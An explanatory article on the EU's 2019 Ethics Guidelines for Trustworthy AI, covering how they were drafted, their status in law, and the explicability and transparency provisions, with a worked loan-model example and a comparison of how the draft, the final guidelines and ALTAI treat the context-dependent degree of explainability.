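# The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and how much interpretability each context requires

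## The 2019 guidelines and the terms needed to read them

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. A group of 52 experts published them on 8 April 2019. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, had appointed the group in 2018 and asked it for ethical guidance, but the text is the experts' own.

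Explicability is one of the four ethical principles for AI named in the guidelines. Under it, organisations should keep the processes behind an AI system transparent, say openly what the system can do and what it is for, and explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. The experts added that how much explicability is needed depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output are. That sentence (the context sentence, from here on) sets no threshold, so a bank that scores borrowers and a hospital that ranks patients by risk each have to work out how much explicability their system needs.

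### Fifty-two authors and nine months

The Commission opened a call for members on 9 March 2018 and received nearly 500 applications. On 14 June it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, or AI HLEG. Its notice, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), describes the members as representatives of academia, business and civil society. They included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and engineers from universities, companies in several sectors, consumer organisations and trade unions. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation with a seat in the group, counted 30 men and 22 women.

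The register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the group as informal, temporary and advisory. Its tasks were to recommend policy, help the Commission reach a wider public, and propose ethics guidelines covering fairness, safety, transparency and the effect of AI on fundamental rights. The members first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list the draft guidelines as the first deliverable, ahead of a policy and investment strategy.

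*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is the fullest source on the expert group's discussions. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission. That role makes her an excellent source on procedure, but she is less detached about the merits of the guidelines, which she defends.

The group had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them, and it had to deliver a second report, on policy, to the Commission at about the same time. Members met nine times in person. Their rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but none did. The consensus covered the document as a whole, and according to its first page, individual members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

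The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December and was open for comment for six weeks, during which more than 500 commenters responded. It differs from the final text, though writers sometimes cite one version as if it were the other. The draft had two components of trustworthy AI, five principles and ten requirements, while the final text has three components, four principles and seven requirements. The final text dropped the principle of beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the points the group's members disputed most. Explicability appears under that name in both versions.

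Several commenters wanted the guidelines to say more about how ethical problems differ from one use of AI to another, and the group tried to do so. Others asked what to do when two principles conflict. The final text has a section on such trade-offs, which also says that some conflicts have no ethically acceptable solution and that a system with such a conflict "should not proceed in that form". The longest dispute was over whether to list artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can, as an ethical concern. It lasted until the final hour of the last meeting. Smuha mentions no comparable dispute over explicability.

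Smuha's account suggests why the text leaves the question of degree so open. The members could agree on a single framework for all AI systems, she writes, but they thought it would be wrong to apply it uniformly because the ethical issues vary so much with context. A second reason, inferred from the procedure rather than given by Smuha, is that 52 people from rival camps had to sign the document within nine months, which made a numerical standard unlikely.

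### What the guidelines are in law

The guidelines are voluntary. They create no legal rights or duties, and they do not state the Commission's official position. However, a company that ignores them may well break an existing law that covers the same subjects, such as data protection or product safety law.

Some commenters on the draft criticised this status. They said that the draft conflated law and ethics, and that it could serve as "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to prevent binding regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to review the wording. This led, among other changes, to splitting the draft's first component, which had combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles, into a legal part and an ethical part. The final text also repeats that the guidelines do not replace current or future regulation and do not aim to deter it.

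Smuha thinks critics are wrong to blame the expert group for the guidelines being voluntary, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and the group has no power to make law. This defends the group's members but does not fully defend the Commission, which chose the mandate. Her better evidence on that point is the group's second report, the policy recommendations of June 2019, in which the same experts asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

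The Commission responded on the day of publication with *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2019) 168, 2019), a Communication, which is a policy statement without binding force. It welcomed the experts' work as valuable input, supported the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. It also noted that a system suggesting an unsuitable book is far less dangerous than one misdiagnosing a cancer, and could therefore be supervised less strictly. The Communication names the seven requirements but does not list the four principles, so it supports explicability only through the transparency requirement.

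The Commission rarely issues a Communication on an expert group's report, because every commissioner's cabinet and every department has to agree to it. Smuha puts the number of active expert groups at around 700.

### From three components to a checklist

The final text is 41 pages long and moves from the abstract to the practical. The European Commission hosts the official copy in 23 languages on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

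The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI begin with the three components of trustworthy AI. It should be lawful, meaning it complies with the rules that apply to it; ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, since a system built with good intentions can still do harm. All three should hold throughout a system's life.

The first chapter derives the four principles from fundamental rights, chiefly those in the EU's own Charter. They are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements:

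1. human agency and oversight
2. safety and technical robustness
3. good data governance and respect for privacy
4. transparency
5. fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability

Explicability finds its main expression in the fourth, which has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication.

The third chapter is an assessment list, a set of questions for each requirement. Ó Fathaigh (2019) notes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the list is mainly for developers and deployers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system.

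The assessment list was the least finished part of the guidelines in April 2019. The group had wanted to try it on a few real cases before publishing but ran out of time, so it proposed a public trial instead. That trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with more than 350 participants according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020, and its mandate ended that month.

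### A loan model

Much of the later argument over the guidelines depends on a few technical terms. A small example with invented figures makes them easier to tell apart.

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, meaning fail to repay. It has records of 10,000 past loans, which show each borrower's income, debts, payment history and time in their current job, and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches those records for patterns that connect borrowers' details with repayment. The result is a predictive model, a procedure that takes a new applicant's details and returns an estimate, such as a 31% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%.

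Such a model will sometimes be wrong. *A definition of AI* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on AI's companion paper, says that machine learning always has some percentage of error and defines accuracy as the share of answers that are correct. If this model sorts 90% of applicants correctly, it misplaces 100 in every 1,000. Some of those will get a loan and default. Others will be refused a loan they would have repaid, and the lender will never find out, because they had no loan to repay. The two errors affect different people, which matters when the amount of explanation owed depends on the consequences of error.

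Suppose first that the model is a scorecard. An applicant gets three points for a missed payment in the past year, two if debt repayments take more than 40% of income, and one for less than a year in the current job. The lender refuses anyone with four points or more. A woman who missed a payment and has just changed jobs scores four, so the lender refuses her. She can check the sum herself and see that the job change raised her score from three to four. The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that its own structure shows how it reaches an output.

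Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of models that need no further explanation, but *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) adds the condition that they be small enough for a human to comprehend. A tree with 5,000 branches would be too large to read in practice.

Suppose the lender instead uses a neural network, a web of small processing units joined by thousands of weighted connections. Training has adjusted the weights to fit the old loans. The network puts the same woman at 31%. An engineer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, and still have no reason to give for the refusal. The network is a black box, the term the group's companion paper uses for cases in which nobody can trace back the reason for certain decisions. Secrecy is a different obstacle, since a vendor may refuse to show anyone even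 a scorecard that is easy to understand.

The lender can still try to explain the network from outside. It might run the woman's application again with a clean payment record and see the estimate fall to 14%, then run it with a longer time in the job and see it fall only to 27%. It would conclude that the missed payment weighed more. This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Since 14% is below the cut-off, the lender could also tell her that a clean payment record would have got her the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* describes another kind, in which the applicant learns that similar borrowers in the training data defaulted. All of these describe how the model behaves, but the calculation inside it remains as hard to read as before.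 Whether a description of behaviour is good enough for a refused borrower or a patient is disputed.

### Four words that readers swap

Explicability, explainability, interpretability and traceability sound like variants of one idea. In the loan example they pick out different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The ethical principle: transparent processes, open communication about capabilities and purpose, decisions explainable as far as possible | The lender tells applicants that it uses a model, what the model is for and how far to rely on it, and can account for a refusal |
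| Explainability | The ability to explain a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it | Staff can say how the model produces an estimate, and why the lender adopted it and set the cut-off at 20% |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into an output by inspecting the model itself | High for the scorecard, very low for the network |
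| Traceability | Documentation of data, methods and decisions that lets someone reconstruct how an output came about | The lender can retrieve the loan records, the version of the model and the inputs behind a given refusal |

A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. The neural network may be fully traceable, with every record and version on file, and still be a black box. The scorecard may be interpretable but not traceable if nobody at the lender remembers which data the points came from. A lender with a readable model and complete files still falls short of explicability if it never tells its customers that a model was involved.

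The guidelines name explainability as one part of the transparency requirement, but they don't name interpretability there or among the four principles. A black box with a good post-hoc explanation can count as explainable. A reader who takes "explainable" to mean "interpretable" will therefore think the guidelines are stricter than they are.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI was not entirely consistent in how it defined explainability. Its companion paper, which it published with the draft and called a crude oversimplification, defines explainability as a property of AI systems that can provide some form of explanation for their actions. The final guidelines also apply the word to the human decisions around the system. Software that prints a reason beside each refusal would meet the earlier definition, but the later one would also require someone at the lender to be able to say why the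 cut-off is 20%.

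## What the guidelines ask for under explicability and transparency

The principle of explicability takes up one paragraph on page 13 of the guidelines. The transparency requirement on page 18 and the assessment list at the back are stricter in places, so a company that reads only page 13 will underestimate its task.

### The principle, clause by clause

The guidelines present explicability as necessary if users are to keep trusting AI systems. They ask for three things: transparent processes, open communication about the systems' capabilities and purpose, and decisions that can be explained "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, directly or indirectly. In the loan example, the refusal directly affects the woman and indirectly affects her husband, who wanted to buy a house with her.

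The words "to the extent possible" qualify only the requirement that decisions be explainable. A lender can cite technical difficulty as a reason for not explaining why a decision came out as it did, but not as a reason for hiding that it uses a model or what the model is for.

How much explanation is possible also depends on whether the company has already chosen its system. Once the lender has installed a neural network, it may have no reason to give for a refusal, although it could have had one for every refusal if it had chosen the scorecard. The paragraph leaves open whether the limit refers to the system a company has or to the one it could have built. If only the existing system counts, a company can excuse itself from explaining by choosing a model that nobody can explain.

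The guidelines' main argument for explicability is that people cannot duly contest a decision without an explanation of it. For example, if a woman who was refused credit knows that a missed payment counted against her, she can send in a bank statement showing that she paid. An explanation must meet a higher standard to support a challenge than to win trust. A vague or false explanation may reassure a customer, but one that helps her contest a refusal has to be true and specific to her case.

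In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) gave a further reason: well-informed users can better judge how far to rely on a system. They added that users should be able to see and correct the personal details a system uses, such as age or interests. Correcting a wrong entry is the simplest way to contest a decision, and it works even when the system is a black box.

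Explicability is partly a means to fairness, another of the guidelines' four principles. Fairness has a procedural side, which is that people should be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and by the humans who operate them, and to obtain redress. According to the guidelines, this means that people must be able to identify who is accountable for a decision, and that the process behind it should be explicable. Any explanation can therefore be judged by whether it helps people contest a decision and obtain redress.

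The guidelines also link explicability to Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 47* page, people whose rights under EU law have been violated are entitled to an effective remedy before a tribunal and to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time. The article does not mention explanations, so the connection is an inference. Someone who does not know why a decision went against her can hardly tell whether it violated a right, and has little to put before a judge. The article is also narrower than the ethical principle. A lender that turns someone down on sound commercial grounds may violate no right under EU law, but under the guidelines it should still explain the refusal as far as it can.

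### When nobody can explain the output

The guidelines concede that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs led to it. Under the guidelines, such cases may require other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

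Auditability means that internal or external reviewers can assess a system's algorithms, data and design process. The guidelines call for independent audits to be possible where a system affects fundamental rights or safety, but the company need not always publish its business model or intellectual property. In the loan example, an auditor may therefore see a good deal of information that the borrower will not. Gasparotti and Hoffmann approve of this limit on disclosure because they fear that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to innovate.

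Suppose the lender keeps its neural network and adopts all three measures. Because the system is traceable, staff can retrieve the woman's file and may discover that the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. An auditor can test whether the network penalises certain neighbourhoods by running pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode. The lender can tell applicants that the model gets about one case in ten wrong and that it learned from very few self-employed borrowers. All of this is useful, and some of it could overturn a refusal. But if the woman's file is correct and the audit finds no problem, she still does not know why the network put her at 31%.

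The measures therefore protect applicants as a group better than they help an individual argue her case. The condition about fundamental rights might partly make up for this, depending on what "the system as a whole" includes. Smuha recounts that some critics of the draft objected to the idea of trusting a machine because they thought trust belongs between people. The group responded with a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness concerns the technology together with the people and organisations around it. If the condition on page 13 also covers those people and organisations, whether a black box passes might depend on whether someone, such as a loan officer, can reopen a case from scratch.

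The European Commission reasoned similarly about human oversight in its April 2019 Communication. Other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Neither the guidelines nor the Communication specifies how much testing would make up for a missing explanation.

A later court case suggests that in some settings no substitute for an explanation is enough. In *Ligue des droits humains*, human rights groups challenged an EU directive under which states screen airline passengers' records for serious threats to public safety. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a narrowed version of the directive. According to Rotenberg (2022), it also ruled out machine learning for this screening, because the technology's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. A post on the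 constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court connected this opacity with Article 47, since such systems may deprive people of effective judicial protection. The ruling concerns screening by the state and does not determine how interpretable a bank's credit model must be. But it supports the experts' argument that a person needs reasons to contest a decision, and it makes their list of substitutes look less adequate wherever someone must be able to go to court.

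### The three parts of transparency

The transparency requirement covers the data, the system and the business model. It starts with traceability, so the documentation should include how the organisation gathered and labelled its data. When a decision turns out to be wrong, these records help staff find the cause and prevent a repetition. They also make the system easier to audit and explain.

The guidelines also ask for explainability, which has a technical and a human side. On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the decisions a system makes. Taken alone, this would rule out black boxes, and it is hard to reconcile with the concession five pages earlier. On the human side, an organisation should be able to explain how far the system influences the organisation's decisions, why it designed the system as it did and why it uses it at all. The lender would have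 to disclose whether its loan officers ever overrule the model and why it preferred a model to their judgement. It can answer these questions whatever model it uses, so using a black box does not excuse it from answering them.

The third part is communication. An AI system should not pass itself off as a human, and people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. They should be able to deal with a person instead where this is needed to comply with fundamental rights. The organisation should also communicate the system's capabilities and limits, possibly including its level of accuracy, in a way that suits the use. The European Commission added in its summary that users should know which people are responsible for the system.

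### A "suitable explanation" and its limits

The requirement is strongest for systems that significantly affect people's lives. People should be able to demand a "suitable explanation" of such a system's decision-making process. The explanation should be timely and fit the expertise of the person who receives it, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The woman who was refused might get half a page in plain language, soon enough to apply elsewhere before she loses the house. A financial supervisor might get test results and the reasoning behind the cut-off, and a researcher might get the structure of the network and a description of its training data.

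The guidelines create no legal rights, although the word "demand" suggests them. Data protection law already provided limited rights of this kind. A footnote in the guidelines notes that people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved and a right to contest the decision.

The sentence about suitable explanations does not contain the words "to the extent possible". It is unclear whether it is consistent with page 13, where those words do appear, and the European Commission's own summaries support different readings. In the Communication, the Commission wrote that organisations should provide explainability "to the extent possible", adapted to the persons involved, and did not mention the possibility of demanding an explanation. On its web page about the guidelines, it wrote that AI systems and their decisions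 should come with explanations adapted to the stakeholder, without any such limit. Both summaries are short, so the differences may be unintended, but a company could cite whichever one supports the reading it prefers.

Gasparotti and Hoffmann read the passage as limiting explainability. In their summary, decision-making processes must be as explainable as possible if the system has a significant impact on people's lives, and explainability must be weighed against accuracy. This is narrower than the original. The guidelines state what people can demand when the impact is significant, but they do not exempt organisations from explaining when the impact is small, and page 13 extends the duty to explain, as far as possible, to decisions generally.

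On a stricter reading, being unable to explain a system is no excuse when its impact is significant, so an organisation that cannot give a suitable explanation should not use it. The word "whenever" supports this reading, but the paragraph on black boxes counts against it. There the experts accepted substitutes for explanation, subject only to the condition about fundamental rights, and made no exception for systems with a large impact.

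The guidelines are consistent if the two passages are read as asking organisations to explain different things. Page 13 is about decisions, and its concession is about particular outputs, while the sentence on page 18 is about the decision-making process. A lender with a neural network can always describe its process: which data it collects, what the network estimates, how often it errs, where the cut-off lies and who can overrule it. But the lender may be unable to explain why the network's estimate for a particular applicant was 31%.

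The drawback of that consistency is that a description of the process gives the woman only part of what she needs to contest the decision, and the experts justified explicability by the need to contest decisions. She can object to an outdated record or to the use of a detail that the lender should not have collected, but she cannot argue that the network gave too much weight to one late payment in an otherwise clean history, because she has no way of knowing that it did. "Suitable" could mean suitable for contesting the decision, which would close this gap, but the guidelines do not define the word.

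### Trading explainability against accuracy

Under this requirement, the experts also warned that an organisation may have to choose between a system's explainability and its accuracy, because increasing either one may reduce the other. They did not estimate how often this happens.

Suppose the lender's scorecard sorts 88% of applicants correctly and its network 90%. Choosing the network would mean 20 fewer wrong results per 1,000 applicants, but every refused applicant would lose a reason they could have checked. Under the passage on trade-offs on page 20, the lender should identify the interests and values at stake, openly acknowledge that they conflict, and assess what each option would mean for ethical principles and fundamental rights. It should give reasons for its choice and document them. Whoever makes the decision is accountable for it and should keep reviewing whether it is appropriate.

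This procedure does not specify how much accuracy to give up for a better explanation. Two lenders with the same figures could both follow it faithfully, and one could choose the scorecard and the other the network. Gasparotti and Hoffmann criticised the lack of solutions or worked examples and judged the guidelines too vague for anyone to implement directly. They proposed that developers tell the public how they resolved such conflicts, which they thought would neither harm companies nor burden them much. They offered no figures on the burden, but the claim is plausible because, under the guidelines, the company already writes its reasons down. Publishing those reasons would let outsiders compare the two lenders, which they cannot do when the reasons stay in an internal file.

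The experts did set a limit on trade-offs. If none is ethically acceptable, the system's development, deployment and use "should not proceed in that form". Smuha explains that when the group added its guidance on conflicts between principles, it stressed that this did not make every principle negotiable. Page 13 gives human dignity as an example of something that nobody may weigh against other goods.

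The words "in that form" leave room for redesign. The lender might go back to the scorecard, or keep the network only for approving loans and have an officer decide every possible refusal. But the lender, which has money at stake, judges whether any acceptable trade-off exists, and the guidelines provide no outside body to check that judgement. The European Commission's Communication describes trade-offs as often unavoidable and asks organisations to address them in "a rational and methodological manner" and to account for them. Unlike the guidelines, it does not say that some systems should not go ahead.

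### The questions in the 2019 checklist

Under traceability, the pilot assessment list asks whether a team has documented how it designed, trained and tested the system, and what the system decided. The documentation could also cover what the outcome would have been in other cases, such as for other groups of users. Under communication, the list asks whether users know that they are dealing with an AI system and whether they learn the reasons and criteria behind its results. Under accountability, it asks whether the team has documented its decisions on trade-offs.

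The list's questions on explainability go further than the principle does. One is whether the team has ensured that the system's choices can be explained in a way all users can understand. A team with a black box would have to answer no, although page 13 makes allowance for black boxes. The guidelines also ask whether the team designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and whether it researched and tried to use "the simplest and most interpretable model possible" for the application. Another question is whether the team can examine the model's interpretability after training, or has access to the model's internal workflow.

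Page 13 leaves unclear whether "possible" refers to the system a company has or to the one it could have built. The question about the simplest model bears on this, because a team that has to report whether it tried a simpler model can no longer assume a black box is its only option. The pressure is mild, however, since a lender that built a scorecard, found it two points less accurate and chose the network can truthfully answer yes. Answering no has no set consequence, because the experts warned against treating the list as a box-ticking exercise.

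The idea nevertheless appears in engineering advice. SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible* is one of 46 practices in a catalogue for building machine-learning software. The catalogue marks it as addressing requirements from the EU guidelines and ranks it as advanced. The entry is evidence that people who write for engineers took up the question, but not that engineers changed their models because of it.

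The European Commission records that companies could comment on the pilot list through an open survey or by uploading feedback to the European AI Alliance, an online forum, and that the organisers held in-depth interviews with selected organisations. A revised list replaced the pilot questions in July 2020.

In a passage on technical methods, the experts wrote that explaining systems based on neural networks was still an open challenge. They added that small changes in the data can drastically change the output, causing a system, for example, to mistake a school bus for an ostrich. They considered research on explanation methods vital for reliability and for informing users.

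Before the group began drafting, a contribution to the input that the European Commission collected for the group's first workshop had listed several related unsolved problems: interpretability had no formal definition, there was no objective measure of how interpretable a model is, and nobody had run experiments on how long a person needs to understand an explanation. Without an objective measure, a team choosing between a decision tree with 40 branches and a scorecard with 25 entries has to judge for itself which is "the most interpretable model possible".

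## Why the needed degree is left to context

The experts ended the guidelines' paragraph on explicability by stating that the degree needed is "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" if the output is wrong. Their one example, in footnote 33, is that inaccurate shopping recommendations may raise little ethical concern, unlike a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole.

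The consequences of an error differ so much between the two examples that almost anyone can agree with the footnote. A shopper who sees the wrong shoes loses a few seconds, while a prisoner wrongly rated as dangerous may spend extra years in prison, and one wrongly rated as harmless may hurt someone. Most of the systems that people argue about fall between these extremes, such as those behind a refused loan or a higher insurance premium, and the footnote gives no example from that range.

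The examples also differ in more than severity. A shopper can ignore a recommendation or go to another shop, but a prisoner cannot choose another parole board. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports an argument that black-box decisions by public authorities undermine human dignity, and notes that people cannot switch to another provider as they can in the private sector. If that is why parole calls for more explanation, a bank could owe its applicants less explanation than a public housing office does, even where a refusal hurts them equally. The footnote leaves open whether severity or the power of the state explains the difference.

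### From the 2018 draft to the 2020 checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft of December 2018 did not vary its explicability requirements with the stakes. It required systems that people "at varying levels of comprehension and expertise" could understand, and openness about the intentions of those who build and use them. Individuals could also request evidence of the baseline parameters and instructions behind a decision.

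The group had taken the principle from AI4People, a project that sorted existing ethical principles for AI under four headings from medical ethics and added explicability as a fifth. Four of the project's thirteen authors were also in the expert group. The project had chosen the unusual word to cover both whether people can understand a system and whether someone is accountable for it, so explicability was broader than explainability from the start.

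The draft did mention context, but only in a passage on AI systems that act with some autonomy. The experts wrote that the correct approach to assuring explicability, along with safety, accuracy, privacy and other properties, "heavily depends" on the details of the system, its area of application, level of autonomy and impact on individuals, communities or society. This claim is weaker than the later one, because a hospital and a shop might need different methods to make their systems explicable and still owe people the same amount of explicability.

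The draft set a high standard for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. People without expertise were supposed to be able to understand the "causality" of the process behind a decision and how organisations use that process. "Causality" here presumably means what led to the decision, since few predictive models can show what causes people to default or reoffend. Even on that reading, a lender with a neural network would struggle to meet the standard. The final text instead lets people demand a "suitable explanation", which changes the test from what a layperson understands to what an organisation supplies.

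By April 2019 the experts had written the dependence on context into the principle, in the same paragraph as the new concession on black boxes. They may have been responding to commenters who, as Smuha recounts, had asked for more on context, though that is an inference from the timing. Lawyers who compared the two versions in Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* cited other changes as examples of fuller treatment, including how the guidelines relate to existing legislation and how to reconcile competing ethical requirements.

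The AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* changed the wording again in July 2020. It replaces "explicability" with "explainability" and drops the word "highly". The degree needed now depends on the context and on the severity of the consequences of inaccurate output "to human life".

Taken literally, "to human life" covers only errors that can kill. That would exclude refused loans and a system that wrongly keeps a harmless prisoner in jail, although parole was the experts' own example of a serious case. The experts more likely meant consequences for the way people live, which would cover both cases but exclude very little. A company that wanted to explain less could still cite the literal meaning.

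| | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The approach to assuring explicability and six other properties | The degree of explicability needed | The degree of explainability needed |
| What it depends on | Details of the system, area of application, autonomy, impact on individuals, communities or society | Context and severity of the consequences of a wrong output | Context and severity of the consequences of wrong output "to human life" |
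| What affected people should get | An understanding of the "causality" of the process, if the impact is significant | A "suitable explanation" on demand, if the impact is significant | Decisions "explained to and understood by" them, as far as possible |
| Question about trying the simplest model | No | Yes | No |

ALTAI is stricter than the guidelines in one respect. As far as possible, the organisation must explain its decisions, not just be able to explain them, and the people affected must understand those decisions.

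The questions that follow are much weaker. The two under explainability are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. The question about the simplest and most interpretable model is gone. Of the thirteen questions on transparency, six are about traceability and five about communication.

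Both explainability questions refer to "users", and the AI HLEG defines an end-user as the person who ultimately uses the system, whether a consumer or a professional. The user of a parole system is the parole board, so a prison service could answer yes to both questions without telling the prisoner anything, although the introductory text does mention the people affected. The questions also do not vary with the stakes, so the shop and the prison service answer the same two.

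ALTAI's glossary also explains interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", which does not distinguish between reading a model directly and describing it from outside. A lender using only the 2020 list would find little to suggest that a scorecard and a neural network with a post-hoc explanation are different choices.

The European Commission presents ALTAI as a self-assessment checklist that turns principles into concrete steps. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the online version produces recommendations and a chart of how far a system adheres to each of the seven requirements. The chart serves only to show where the organisation could improve. It is based on the organisation's own answers, so if the organisation underestimates the severity of its errors, the chart will reflect that.

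### Four promised checklists

In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI planned to make context more definite. It wrote that anyone using the assessment list must tailor it to the case at hand, and promised to show how in the final version. It named four uses: healthcare diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The group chose these with input from its members and the European AI Alliance, and asked commenters what was particularly sensitive about each.

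The final text contains none of the four tailored lists, unsurprisingly given how short of time the group was. But their absence matters more for explicability than for most of the other requirements. To write a list for insurance premiums, the experts would have had to say how much explanation a driver should get when a model raises her premium by, say, €200 a year. Footnote 33 does not cover cases in that range. A list for law enforcement would have shown how much explanation they thought a prisoner should get, and not only that it should be more than a shopper gets.

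The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) also leaves open how much interpretability each context requires. It lets organisations draw on the elements relevant to their system, or add others "as they see fit", taking their sector into account. The experts had promised to demonstrate this tailoring, but ALTAI leaves it to companies, which also bear the cost if they set a stricter standard.

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

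The experts' reasons for leaving the degree open are scattered across the texts. One is that the draft covers AI in general, and its scope section notes that a system recommending songs is less sensitive than one recommending a critical medical treatment. The draft also says that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning, which has to respond to details that general guidelines cannot capture. This is a good reason not to fix a degree for every system in advance, but the experts could still have listed the factors that matter or given an example of an intermediate case.

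Footnote 33 suggests another reason, proportionality, which means that an organisation should do more when the error is worse. An example in the draft's passage on accountability complicates this. If a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may put things right. If a system discriminates, an explanation and an apology might be at least as important as money. These cases differ in the kind of wrong, and the sums involved could be identical, so a sentence that mentioned only severity would not distinguish them.

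Technical limits, the remaining possible reason, determine how much explanation a system can give but do not change how much a person needs. A prisoner, for example, needs reasons just as much when the prison service uses a neural network. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* discusses the context sentence directly after the experts' admission that it is sometimes impossible to explain how a system reached a decision. The two are also side by side in the guidelines, but they concern different questions.

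*Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy documents from the EU, the United States and Britain, suggests a reason that the guidelines do not state. It connects the experts' approach with the EU's principle of regulatory proportionality, under which rules are stricter where the possible harm is more severe. On this reading, an organisation judges how much explicability is needed by the level of risk. The connection is plausible, and the Commission was thinking along similar lines in 2019. But the guidelines describe only a low and a high level of need, with none in between.

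*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) describes a debate in which some authors would limit explainability to high-risk systems, while others would set its degree by weighing its benefits for society against its drawbacks. The context sentence mentions the harm an error can do, which is roughly what an explanation might help prevent, but leaves out the drawbacks of providing one, namely expense, lower accuracy or lost trade secrets. The guidelines deal with lost accuracy elsewhere, in the passage on trade-offs.

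### What "context" and "degree" can cover

The guidelines leave to context the degree of explicability, which covers more than interpretability. If a prison service accepts that parole decisions need a high degree of explicability, it could replace its neural network with a scorecard. Or it could keep the network, store every version of it, commission yearly audits and publish the error rates. Either approach would increase explicability, but only the scorecard would let a prisoner check how his score was calculated.

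ALTAI leaves the prison service with the same options as before. Its use of the term "explainability" seems to narrow the choice, but it counts traceability, auditability and open communication as "explainability measures" for black boxes.

Explainability has several dimensions, so a system has no single degree of it that could be raised or lowered. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an engineering paper, defines a system as explainable only for a particular target group, in a particular context and with respect to a particular thing that needs explaining. A parole system might be explainable to its developers with respect to how it weighs previous convictions, but not explainable to prisoners at all. The same paper notes that engineers can produce provably correct models of a system but struggle to model its context completely, because models of context always idealise. The experts therefore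 made the required degree depend on context, which is the hardest part to specify.

*Explanatory pragmatism* shows how much the purpose can matter, using a medical model that predicts whether patients will recover consciousness. The model is fairly simple and its parts correspond well to things researchers recognise, so it is explainable enough for further research. It is not explainable enough for a hospital deciding whether to adopt it, because nobody knows enough about the conditions that make its predictions reliable or whether they hold for the hospital's patients. It also falls short for a clinician at the bedside, who cannot tell how the biological mechanisms it relies on connect to those behind other evidence. Both shortfalls come from gaps in medical knowledge, so a simpler model would not remove them. The stakes rise between the laboratory and the bedside, as the context sentence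 would lead one to expect, but the clinician needs a different kind of explanation, and more of the researcher's kind would not help.

The meaning of "context" varies just as much. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) divides context into four groups of factors, only one of which includes possible harm. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study in which experts discussed explanations under EU data protection law, context extends well beyond the audience for an explanation to the sector, the country, the legal framework and how that framework applies to the decision. One lawyer in the study cared mainly about whether an efficient procedure existed, regardless of how understandable the rules were. In a country where refused borrowers can take their case to an ombudsman for free, that lawyer might accept a less detailed explanation than the guidelines' argument about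 contesting decisions suggests.

Context can also lower the degree when the stakes are high. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of arguments about systems that support clinical decisions, found some authors who want more explanation as decisions become more far-reaching or more automated, and some who think a lack of alternatives can excuse a lack of explanation, for example in regions with few specialists. An error in such a region may be as deadly as anywhere else, so severity is a reason for more explanation, while the shortage of specialists is a reason for less. The experts linked "context" and "severity" only with an "and", which does not help an organisation when the two call for different degrees of explanation.

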